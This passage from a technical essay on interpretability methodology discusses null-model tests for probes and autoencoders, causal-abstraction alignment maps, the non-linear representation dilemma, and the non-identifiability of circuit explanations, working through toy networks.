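| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most because it comes from interventions, which researchers often turn to when they distrust descriptions. Still, these autoencoders are less random than the word suggests. The third baseline left a good deal of room for learning, since each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Under this rule, a direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

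Researchers don't know the true features of a real network, so in one experiment they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce the activations fairly well without finding the features that generated them.

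### From comparison to p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns these comparisons into a general statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the explanation is no better than what the method would return for random computation. The researcher carries out four steps:

1. Choose a test statistic, T, that measures how well an explanation fits. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on new examples. For a saliency method, it could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the input.
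2. Apply the method to the real network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Create B null models, such as copies of the network with random weights. Apply the whole method to each one, including the training of a new probe, and record its T.
4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null models with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

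The extra 1 counts the real network alongside the random ones. If the null hypothesis is true, the real network is in effect one more random network, so it is equally likely to finish anywhere in a ranking of all B + 1 networks. Its chance of finishing first is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 null models this minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Without the extra 1, a network that beat all 20 random ones would get a p-value of 0, which would greatly overstate the evidence from 20 comparisons.

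The test is valid with any number of null models, meaning that a true null hypothesis has at most a 5 percent chance of producing a p-value of 0.05 or less. Reaching 0.05 takes at least nineteen null models, because the smallest possible p-value with nineteen is 1/20. Testing many layers at this threshold repeats the mistake made with the salmon. For twelve layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, to about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null models to reach. Using the accuracy of each network's best layer as T requires fewer, because it leaves only one comparison. The best of twelve layers is then chosen for the random networks as well as the real one.

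### Three experiments with probes

The paper applies the test to three properties, with 100 random networks for each. The first property is whether a film review is positive or negative. The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on every layer. Every probe did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from that of the same layer in BERT networks with random weights.

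A probe can classify sentiment from a random network's activations because "terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations, and the probe can learn from labelled reviews which is which. BERT's advantage over the random network grew in later layers, so BERT may well compute something about sentiment that this test was too weak to confirm. But a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited every layer with an understanding of sentiment.

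The researchers tested the second property, part of speech, on 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage over those networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

For the third, they trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from Pythia-160m's activations on place names. This repeated part of a 2024 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models represent where places are. The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. It is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one.

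The probes reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone, before the network had done any computation. Presumably the names of nearby places occur in similar texts, so training gives them similar embeddings. The null models kept these embeddings but had random weights in all the later layers. By their last layer, R² had fallen only to about 0.38, so the random layers preserved most of the geographic information. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among the random networks.

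So Pythia's later layers add something to the geography in its embeddings. With a figure of 25, the difference is very unlikely to be an accident, but it could still be small, because random networks of the same design vary little and even a small improvement can stand out clearly against them. Anyone who claims that the later layers build a map of the world should report the improvement over the random networks, because much of the total R² was there from the start.

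### Choosing the null model

If the Pythia experiment had also randomised the embeddings, it would have measured everything that training contributed, including the geographic information in the embeddings. What a null model can test depends on which structure it destroys and which it preserves.

| What we randomise or replace | What stays the same | What we can find out |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture and input | Whether the result depends on training at all |
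| All weights except the embeddings | The embeddings | Whether the later layers add anything |
| The weights of one block of layers | The rest of the network | Whether the result depends on that block |
| The orientation of the activations | Their lengths and the angles between them | Whether the result depends on particular neurons or directions |
| The direction being studied | The activations | Whether this direction does better than an arbitrary one |
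| The labels | The network and the text | Whether the method would fit any labels |
| The final network, with an early checkpoint | Architecture and training data | Whether the result appears before the model acquires the behaviour |

Some of these controls are useless for certain methods. Suppose we multiply each activation vector *x* by a random rotation *R*. If we then train a new linear probe, it can learn the weights *Rw* instead of *w*, and since (*Rw*)·(*Rx*) = *w*·*x*, it will make the same predictions as before. The comparison would show no difference even if the trained network computed the property. But if the claim is that a particular neuron or a fixed direction carries the information, we don't retrain anything, and the rotation should ruin the result.

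Small differences in how we randomise can also matter. Heap and colleagues found that networks with newly randomised weights resembled the trained network more than the untrained original did. They had drawn the new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and they suspect the untrained network differed more partly because its weights were on a different scale. Someone who used only the untrained network for comparison might have mistaken the effect of scale for the effect of learned features.

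We also need to know how much the control results vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests probes on examples they weren't trained on, and compares them with two controls, random labels and random directions. The controls differ more in their spread than in their averages. Suppose a probe scores 0.70 and both controls average 0.50. If one control has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other 0.15, the probe is four standard deviations above the first average but only 1.3 above the second. The 0.20 difference alone doesn't show that the second result could easily be luck.

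For a refusal feature, a good null model is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before it learned to refuse. If a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones equally well there, it is detecting the subject of the request, and its accuracy is no evidence that it has found the mechanism of refusal. This comparison is more informative than the more obvious ones, a random network and shuffled labels. The probe would probably do well on a random network, because information about words such as "bomb" passes through it. Shuffled labels would show only that the probe isn't memorising.

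These tests are usually easy to run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that rotating the activations, resetting one block or shuffling the labels takes at most one run of the network and no retraining. Early checkpoints are the exception, because they are available only if the developer saved and released them.

### Information that was already there

A network may have a property even when an account of that property does no better on the real network than on a null model. For example, the outer layers of BERT contain information about parts of speech, although they were indistinguishable from random layers on this task. Much of that information is available from the embeddings and survives random processing, so the comparison shows only that we can't conclude those layers computed it.

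Heap and colleagues raise the related possibility that the features an autoencoder finds in a random network may describe that network correctly, because it still performs a simple computation that preserves or amplifies structure in its input. Finding a feature for the word "the" in a random network counts against the claim that the network learned the feature, or that the feature is part of some more complex ability, but not against the claim that a direction is active on "the". We therefore have to decide which claim we are testing before we choose a null model, because a random network lacks some mechanisms but not others.

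The test is more informative when no single word or symbol reveals the answer. In a 2024 study cited by Heap and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks that process chess games and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may differ because a concept often coincides with a rare word, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way.

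### Passing for the wrong reason

A method that responds to the network may still describe it wrongly. Suppose we explain every classification by reporting the sum of the network's weights. The explanation changes whenever we randomise the weights, so it passes the test that guided backpropagation failed, but it doesn't show why the network chose one label over another. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats passing the weight randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. It also describes how SmoothGrad, which passes, acts as a noisy edge detector on a random network instead of producing pure noise. Some of the detail in SmoothGrad's maps of trained networks could therefore come from the image.

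A low p-value also shows only that random computation of a certain kind rarely produces such a good fit. It leaves open whether the network uses the property and whether a different explanation would fit equally well. Researchers can partly answer the second question by comparing a proposed circuit with random circuits from the same network. The test also assumes that the method treats the real and random networks alike. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that a researcher who matches an algorithm to a network's activations may have so much freedom in choosing the match that the algorithm fits random networks as well.

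## Limiting how an algorithm may be matched to a network

On some accounts, a network carries out a particular algorithm, with one part holding the result of the first step and another the result of the second. To test such an account, a researcher has to specify which activations correspond to which step. This choice plays the same role as the filling instructions in one of Kitcher's argument patterns. If there are too few constraints on it, any algorithm will fit the network.

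The usual framework for these claims is *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Two triangles and two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do a triangle with a square and a smile with a frown. Two triangles and a smile with a frown get a "no". The obvious algorithm is to compare the objects in the first pair, compare those in the second, and check whether the two results agree.

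### Swapping activations in a toy network

The two comparisons give results B₁ and B₂. Each is 1 if its pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and the algorithm outputs "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

A small network can do the same task. This one is adapted from a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. Its inputs, x₁ to x₄, are the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
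- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. h₃ and h₄ work the same way for the second pair. With d₁ = h₁ + h₂ and d₂ = h₃ + h₄, the later layers compute |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂) and replace any negative result with 0. An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

Suppose we think that h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁. In an *interchange intervention*, we run the network on a base input and on a source input, then run it on the base input again with h₁ and h₂ replaced by their values from the source run.

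| Run | Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts the "yes" in the last row because B₁ taken from the source input is 0 and B₂ from the base input is also 0, so the two agree. This is a risky prediction in Popper's sense, because the network's output was "no" for both original inputs.

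*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Here it is 100 percent. If we had matched B₁ to h₁ alone, it would have been 69 percent, because h₁ detects a mismatch only when x₁ is larger than x₂. The network would have given the predicted answer for 11 of the 16 combinations of a first pair from the base and a first pair from the source.

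Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. A layer might hold two quantities, *p* and *q*, in neurons whose values are *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. Neither neuron corresponds to *p*, but half their sum does. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They apply the map to both runs, swap the coordinates assigned to a variable, apply the map's inverse, and let the rest of the network run. In a 2024 study of a network trained on the pairs task, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, but they found matching coordinates after rotating a layer's activation space.

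They found the rotation with *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the map until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. The map is therefore trained on the same kind of prediction it will later be used to test. This search is reasonable only if the map is too simple to produce the right answers by itself.

### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. For example, a machine might alternate between states A and B, while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, s₁ to s₄, over four seconds. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. We could choose other definitions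 to match any other sequence.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a physical system implements a machine only if it would also have followed the machine's rules had it been in a different state or received a different input. Putnam's definitions only relabel what the rock actually did, so they give us no reason to think the rock would have followed the rules in those other cases. Chalmers also required the machine's state to have several components, each realised in the physical system, with the right causal relations between them.

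Interchange interventions put Chalmers's demand into practice by setting one component of the algorithm to a value it didn't have and checking whether the network responds as the rules require. Whether a high score on this test rules out trivial matches like Putnam's depends on the alignment map.

### A map that does the computation itself

A second network for the pairs task shows what can go wrong. It is based on a circuit that Geiger and colleagues discuss, and its middle layer has two neurons. The first, *d*, is 1 if the first pair matches. The second, *e*, is already the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step. The output copies *e* and ignores *d*.

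This network doesn't seem to follow the algorithm, because it never combines two separate comparisons. If we match B₁ to *d* and swap it, the output stays the same, even when it should change under the algorithm.

But suppose we use the alignment map (*d*, *e*) → (*d*, *m*), where *m* is 1 if *d* and *e* are equal and 0 if they aren't. Then *m* always equals B₂, because the answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. So we can work out B₂ from *d* and *e*, although no neuron holds it.

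We can now repeat the swap from the toy network. The map turns the base input, *d* = 1 and *e* = 0, into (1, 0), and the source input, *d* = 0 and *e* = 0, into (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (0, 0). Inverting the map gives *d* = 0 and *e* = 1, because a second coordinate of 0 means that *d* and *e* differ. The network then outputs "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The output also matches the prediction for every other swap, so the score is 100 percent.

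The inverse of the map compared B₁ with B₂ and wrote the correct answer into *e*, and the network only copied it from there.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that researchers can do this far more generally. If an alignment map may be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that meets five conditions:

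- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them one by one. Texts and digital images both qualify.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, there are some activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm a place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
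- The network solves the task.

The first four assumptions are fairly mild for large language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some models may be unable to output certain tokens whatever their activations are, but this seems rare in practice. The fifth limits what "any algorithm" means, so a network that adds numbers can be matched to any method of addition, however strange, but not to a method of playing chess.

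The proof in effect builds the map as a huge lookup table. Since every input produces different activations in a layer, those activations identify the input. The map encodes the input in every coordinate, so whichever coordinate we assign to B₁ determines the value of B₁. If we swap nothing, the map's inverse restores the original activations and the network gives its usual answer, which is correct by the fifth condition.

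After a swap, one coordinate carries the code for the source input and the others carry the code for the base. If this combination never occurs in an ordinary run, we can decide where the inverse of the map sends it, and we choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. We can always pick unused ones, because a layer has uncountably many possible activations and there are only countably many swaps, so the map stays invertible.

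Geiger and colleagues call this a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones in philosophy. The match meets Chalmers's requirement that counterfactuals be correct, because the map contains the correct response to every swap.

### What trained maps can match

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but a researcher might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. One used the neurons as they are, one was linear (a rotation or reflection of the activation space), and one was a small reversible neural network, which can also compute nonlinear functions.

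Their most informative experiment used networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to make three comparisons, *a*, *b* and *c*, and compute "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)". This is logically the same as "*b* and (*a* or *c*)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second formula's. They then tested each network for both algorithms.

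| Algorithm built into the network | Alignment map | Score for that algorithm | Score for the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | neurons or linear | perfect | about 75% |
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | nonlinear | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | neurons or linear | perfect | about 65% |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | nonlinear | perfect | perfect |

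A researcher using the nonlinear map couldn't have told which algorithm was built into the network. The linear map distinguished the two algorithms, but only because the researchers tested both. Because the swaps were chosen to change the correct answer half the time, a swap with no effect would score about 50 percent. Someone who tested only the wrong algorithm and got 75 percent might have reported a partial success.

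Sutter and colleagues studied a small network that was over 99 percent accurate on the pairs task. With linear maps, the scores for algorithms that compare the pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the earlier layers hold those comparisons in a simpler form. Nonlinear maps removed this difference, giving nearly perfect scores in every layer. The most complex maps gave scores over 80 percent even on a network with random weights.

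The exception was an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first object and does everything else in a single final step. Its score stayed around 50 percent with all three kinds of map. The nonlinear map couldn't get above 55 percent even on the 1.28 million swaps it was trained on, but when the researchers trained it on only 1,000, it got over 99 percent of them right. The map was likely too small to represent the enormous function that the proof describes. What a nonlinear map can match therefore depends partly on its size and on how much data it has to fit.

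The experiments on language models used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. The algorithm then picks the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million weights, and only the two largest had learned the task.

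Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to all four models when their weights were still random. These networks fail the theorem's fifth condition, so the proof doesn't cover this result. The perfect match is possible because the score counts only runs with a swap, not the network's unaided answers, and in those runs the map can steer the activations towards the right name. But the two smallest models matched less well after training, perhaps because their activations had become harder for the map to use late in training.

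The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached almost perfect scores only later. The linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

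### Dormant pathways

These results make linear maps look much safer, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a single direction can mislead. For example, three neurons might take the values *x*, 0 and *x* on input *x*. The output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is *x*. The first neuron has no effect on the output. The second could have one but is always 0, so the third seems to carry the signal.

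We can now try the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. The activations are (1, 0, 1) on input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on input 5. If we copy the component along this direction from the second run into the first, we get (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The copying takes information from the first neuron, which the output ignores, and uses it to activate the second, which is normally silent. This makes the direction appear to store the input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion that works through a *dormant* pathway.

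They report such directions in real language models, on the task with two names and on recalling facts, and argue that the feed-forward layers of these models commonly contain them. For the task with two names, however, they also found a direction in the running total between layers that encodes the positions of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", partly because of how Makelov and colleagues test for it. The test removes the part of a direction that the network's next step ignores, then checks whether patching along the rest still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to the third neuron, which both sides accept as a correct answer. Patching that neuron from input 5 into input 1 gives 5, but patching along what remains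 of its direction gives only 1.8, so the neuron seems to fail the test.

This objection depends on a scaling choice. The remaining part has a length of about 0.45, so patching along it moves the activations only a fifth of the way. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is the full 5, which removes the problem in this example. Wu and colleagues note that the original code did rescale, and claim that this makes the problem worse. Even with rescaling, though, the test can't distinguish this direction from the suspect one. With only one output, both reduce to the same direction, so both give 5.

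Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from real models. In the feed-forward layers where Makelov and colleagues reported an illusion on the task with two names, the swaps produced the predicted name between 0 and 4.2 percent of the time. Without the swaps, the model gets 91.6 percent of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the swaps shifted the difference between the two names' scores. Wu and colleagues consider 4 percent a failure to find anything, since they often see much higher accuracies in their own work.

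The underlying disagreement is about coordinates. In the toy example, the sum and the difference of the first two neurons both equal *x*, and we can write the output as the sum minus the difference plus the third neuron, or *x* − *x* + *x*. In this description, the network holds several copies of the input, two of which cancel, and the patch changes one of those two. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is equivalent but find it implausible that so many layers contain such pairs. The dispute has since softened. Sutter and colleagues' reference list names Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the paper that the reply criticised.

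We can judge an account without settling which coordinates are real. If we set the first two neurons to 0 on every input, the output is still *x*. So the patch shows that we can control the network along this direction, but the direction doesn't explain how the network normally gets its answer.

### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps excludes the trick with *d* and *e*, because no linear function can tell whether two numbers are equal. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps can also learn some of the task themselves.

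A linear map can also be very large. In the language-model experiments, each swap replaced half the coordinates of a layer. The 410-million-weight model has 1,024 coordinates per token, and specifying a subspace of half that size takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at 8 bits each. The training data consisted of a million swaps with two possible answers each, so we could list all the answers in a million bits. By the measure we applied to features, this map takes more bits to describe than the results it accounts for. A single direction takes only about 8,000 bits, so it makes sense to limit the number of coordinates as well as the type of map.

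We could instead allow any map and penalise its complexity, but then we have to decide how large the penalty should be. If we forbid nonlinear maps, we may miss what the network does, but if we allow them, we have no principled way to weigh their complexity against their accuracy. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. One way to avoid choosing a penalty is to report scores for maps of varying complexity, on both the trained network and a randomly initialised one. The large Pythia model needed a complex map before training and only a linear one afterwards. We learn something about the network from that difference, whatever penalty we would have chosen.

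Whether testing the map on new inputs protects against a lookup table depends on how much those inputs differ from the training data. In the main language-model experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues could match the algorithm to the random network in this test, but not when the test names were also new. On the trained network, the nonlinear map was still perfect with new names, and the linear one did reasonably well.

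Testing on new inputs would not have exposed every false match. In the experiment with *a*, *b* and *c*, the test inputs were freshly generated, and the nonlinear map still matched the wrong algorithm. New inputs help to catch a map that has memorised answers, but a map that has learned to compute the algorithm will still compute it for similar inputs. We need a rival algorithm to detect that kind of map.

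### Whether "linear only" needs its own evidence

When we restrict the map, we also assume something about the network. If we allow only linear maps, for example, we assume that the network stores the algorithm's variables along directions or in flat subspaces. If that assumption is wrong, we may reject an algorithm that the network uses.

The assumption fails for some networks. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat strings of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. Suppose that the symbol A adds 100 along its direction if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. A value of 110 then means that A occupies both positions. The positions are easy to read from the total, but no rotation puts the 100 and the 10 into separate coordinates, so a linear search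 for "the symbol in second place" would miss it.

The evidence from large language models is more favourable to the assumption that representations are linear. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix, but these shapes can lie within a flat subspace of several dimensions, which a linear map can pick out. However, many studies look only for linear structure and so can't discover a nonlinear variable, which makes the lack of known examples weaker evidence than it seems. Sutter and colleagues add that we can't test the assumption with a version of causal abstraction that relies on it. They noticed that the linear map's score followed the model's performance more closely than the nonlinear map's did, and took this as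 a hint of linear representation, but admit they can't justify the inference formally.

Another argument for linear maps is that the next layer can easily use linearly stored information, since each neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. This justification is independent because it doesn't rely on the score. It makes linear storage plausible but doesn't show that a particular network uses it.

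Geiger and colleagues, who include two of the main developers of causal abstraction, accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem but keep the permissive definition. They argue that even a strange map gives us real control over the network, at least in principle, and answers questions about what would happen if we changed one variable. They therefore count the network as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. In their view, a good explanation helps us predict what the network will do in new circumstances, and its map has to use states that are native to how the network works.

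Their example is a child who has learned the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, we should conclude that the internal state B₂ represents at most sameness within a limited range of objects.

This reply means that a researcher can no longer treat a high interchange-intervention accuracy as showing that an algorithm explains a network's behaviour, even though the score comes from interventions. The researcher also has to say which maps were allowed and why. Geiger and colleagues don't offer a general rule for choosing the maps, and they expect the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks and from one task to another.

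## Comparing the account with rivals that fit equally well

Researchers can fix the terms of an account, state what it rules out, beat the null models and restrict the alignment map, and still find that a different account does just as well. The rival accounts contradict one another but have all passed tests they could have failed, unlike an unfalsifiable account of refusal, which fits whether the network refuses or complies. For example, one person might say that a network adds numbers by combining rotations and another that it looks the sums up in a table. If both accounts predict every answer correctly, the answers give us no reason to prefer either.

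Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its value. If we can measure only the sum of two numbers, *x* + *y* = 10, then *x* is not identifiable. We could find *x* by also measuring *x* − *y*, but not by measuring the sum more often.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to accounts of networks. It treats an account *e* as a device for answering questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were 0. The account's error is

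L(*e*) = the average over questions *q* of D(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. An explanation of the network is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted accounts has the lowest error. Whether this is so depends on which questions we ask and which accounts we permit, as well as on the network.

### Two pathways to one answer

The paper's appendix gives a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

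To find which circuit is responsible, a researcher can test each candidate by setting everything outside it to 0. With B set to 0, the output equals A, which equals X, so the circuit {A} is always right. The circuit {B} is always right for the same reason, and so is {A, B}, because nothing lies outside it. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

Choosing the smallest circuit that works doesn't decide between {A} and {B}, because each has one node. Other general preferences don't help either, because A and B are interchangeable. Swapping their names gives the same network, so any rule that doesn't favour one of them by name gives them equal scores.

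We can separate the three circuits by setting A or B to 1 by hand while X is 0.

| | Output with nothing changed | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of {A} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it implies that setting A makes no difference, and {A} implies the same about B. Only {A, B} makes all the right predictions, so a researcher who had already discarded it for being too large would have rejected the correct circuit.

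A and B always have the same value on ordinary inputs, so the table describes states that the network never reaches by itself. The three circuits are therefore equally good for predicting its normal outputs. But someone who accepts {A} will wrongly expect the network to stop outputting 1 if we delete A. B still carries the input, as in the hydra effect.

The conflict also depends on how strongly researchers word their claims. "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true. The claims conflict when somebody calls A or B *the* circuit and implies that the rest of the network plays no part.

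As long as some permitted account answers every question correctly, asking more questions can only shrink the set of perfect accounts, so researchers can't make an explanation unique by asking fewer. We knew which nodes to set in this network, but in a large model, spare pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal them is an unsolved problem.

### Searching small networks exhaustively

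*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates how common such ties are by searching networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates such that each gate's value followed from the gates feeding into it. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

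They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They required perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different matches in total.

Counting these accounts overstates how different some of them are. For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of a single circuit. One neuron is a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) in half of them and a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) in the other half. The readings differ in whether activations start to count as 1 at −0.003 or at 0.321, so this neuron must be most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. It is most naturally described as tracking how many inputs are 1, but the search couldn't return that description because it allowed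 only logic gates.

Some of the rival algorithms are also hard to tell apart. Two that matched the second network are "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". The listed matches place the steps of both algorithms in the same neurons, and the steps differ only in whether 1 or 0 stands for a given state. However, "at least one input is 1" can go in either of two neurons, which is a real disagreement about location, much like the choice between A and B. So the totals overstate the number of serious rivals, but removing the duplicates would still leave several.

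When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

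Nobody can search a large network this way. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, but searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The part they searched was still tiny, and they acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

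### A dispute about group arithmetic

Rival accounts can also come from different research teams. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which the network has to output. On their account, the network represents each of the two rearrangements as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and picks the rearrangement whose matrix best fits the product.

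In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same task and reported a different algorithm, in which the neurons sort rearrangements into families called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. If one rearrangement moves the second object to fourth place and the next moves the fourth to first, the combination moves the second to first. Enough facts like this leave only one possible answer. It is hard to tell the two accounts apart by looking for patterns in the weights, because the mathematics of cosets is closely tied to that of the matrices, so a network that used cosets would also show traces of the matrices.

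Later that year Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross offered a fuller account that drew on both. They tested it by turning it into a proof, because a correct account of what the weights do should let us guarantee the network's accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs. They used it to guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, and the proof ran about three times faster than trying every pair. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

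This is a promising way to compare rival accounts, because an account that misses part of the mechanism gives a weaker guarantee or needs more brute-force calculation. But it doesn't fully settle the dispute, since the guarantee was below 95 percent for more than half the networks.

### Random circuits as rivals

Researchers can't list every alternative circuit in a language model, but they can compare a proposed circuit with random ones. They often do this with the indirect-object circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2022. The model uses it to complete sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". On their account, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass on a signal to avoid it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit contains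 26 of the model's 144 heads, including backups for the copying heads and a few heads that make the right answer less likely.

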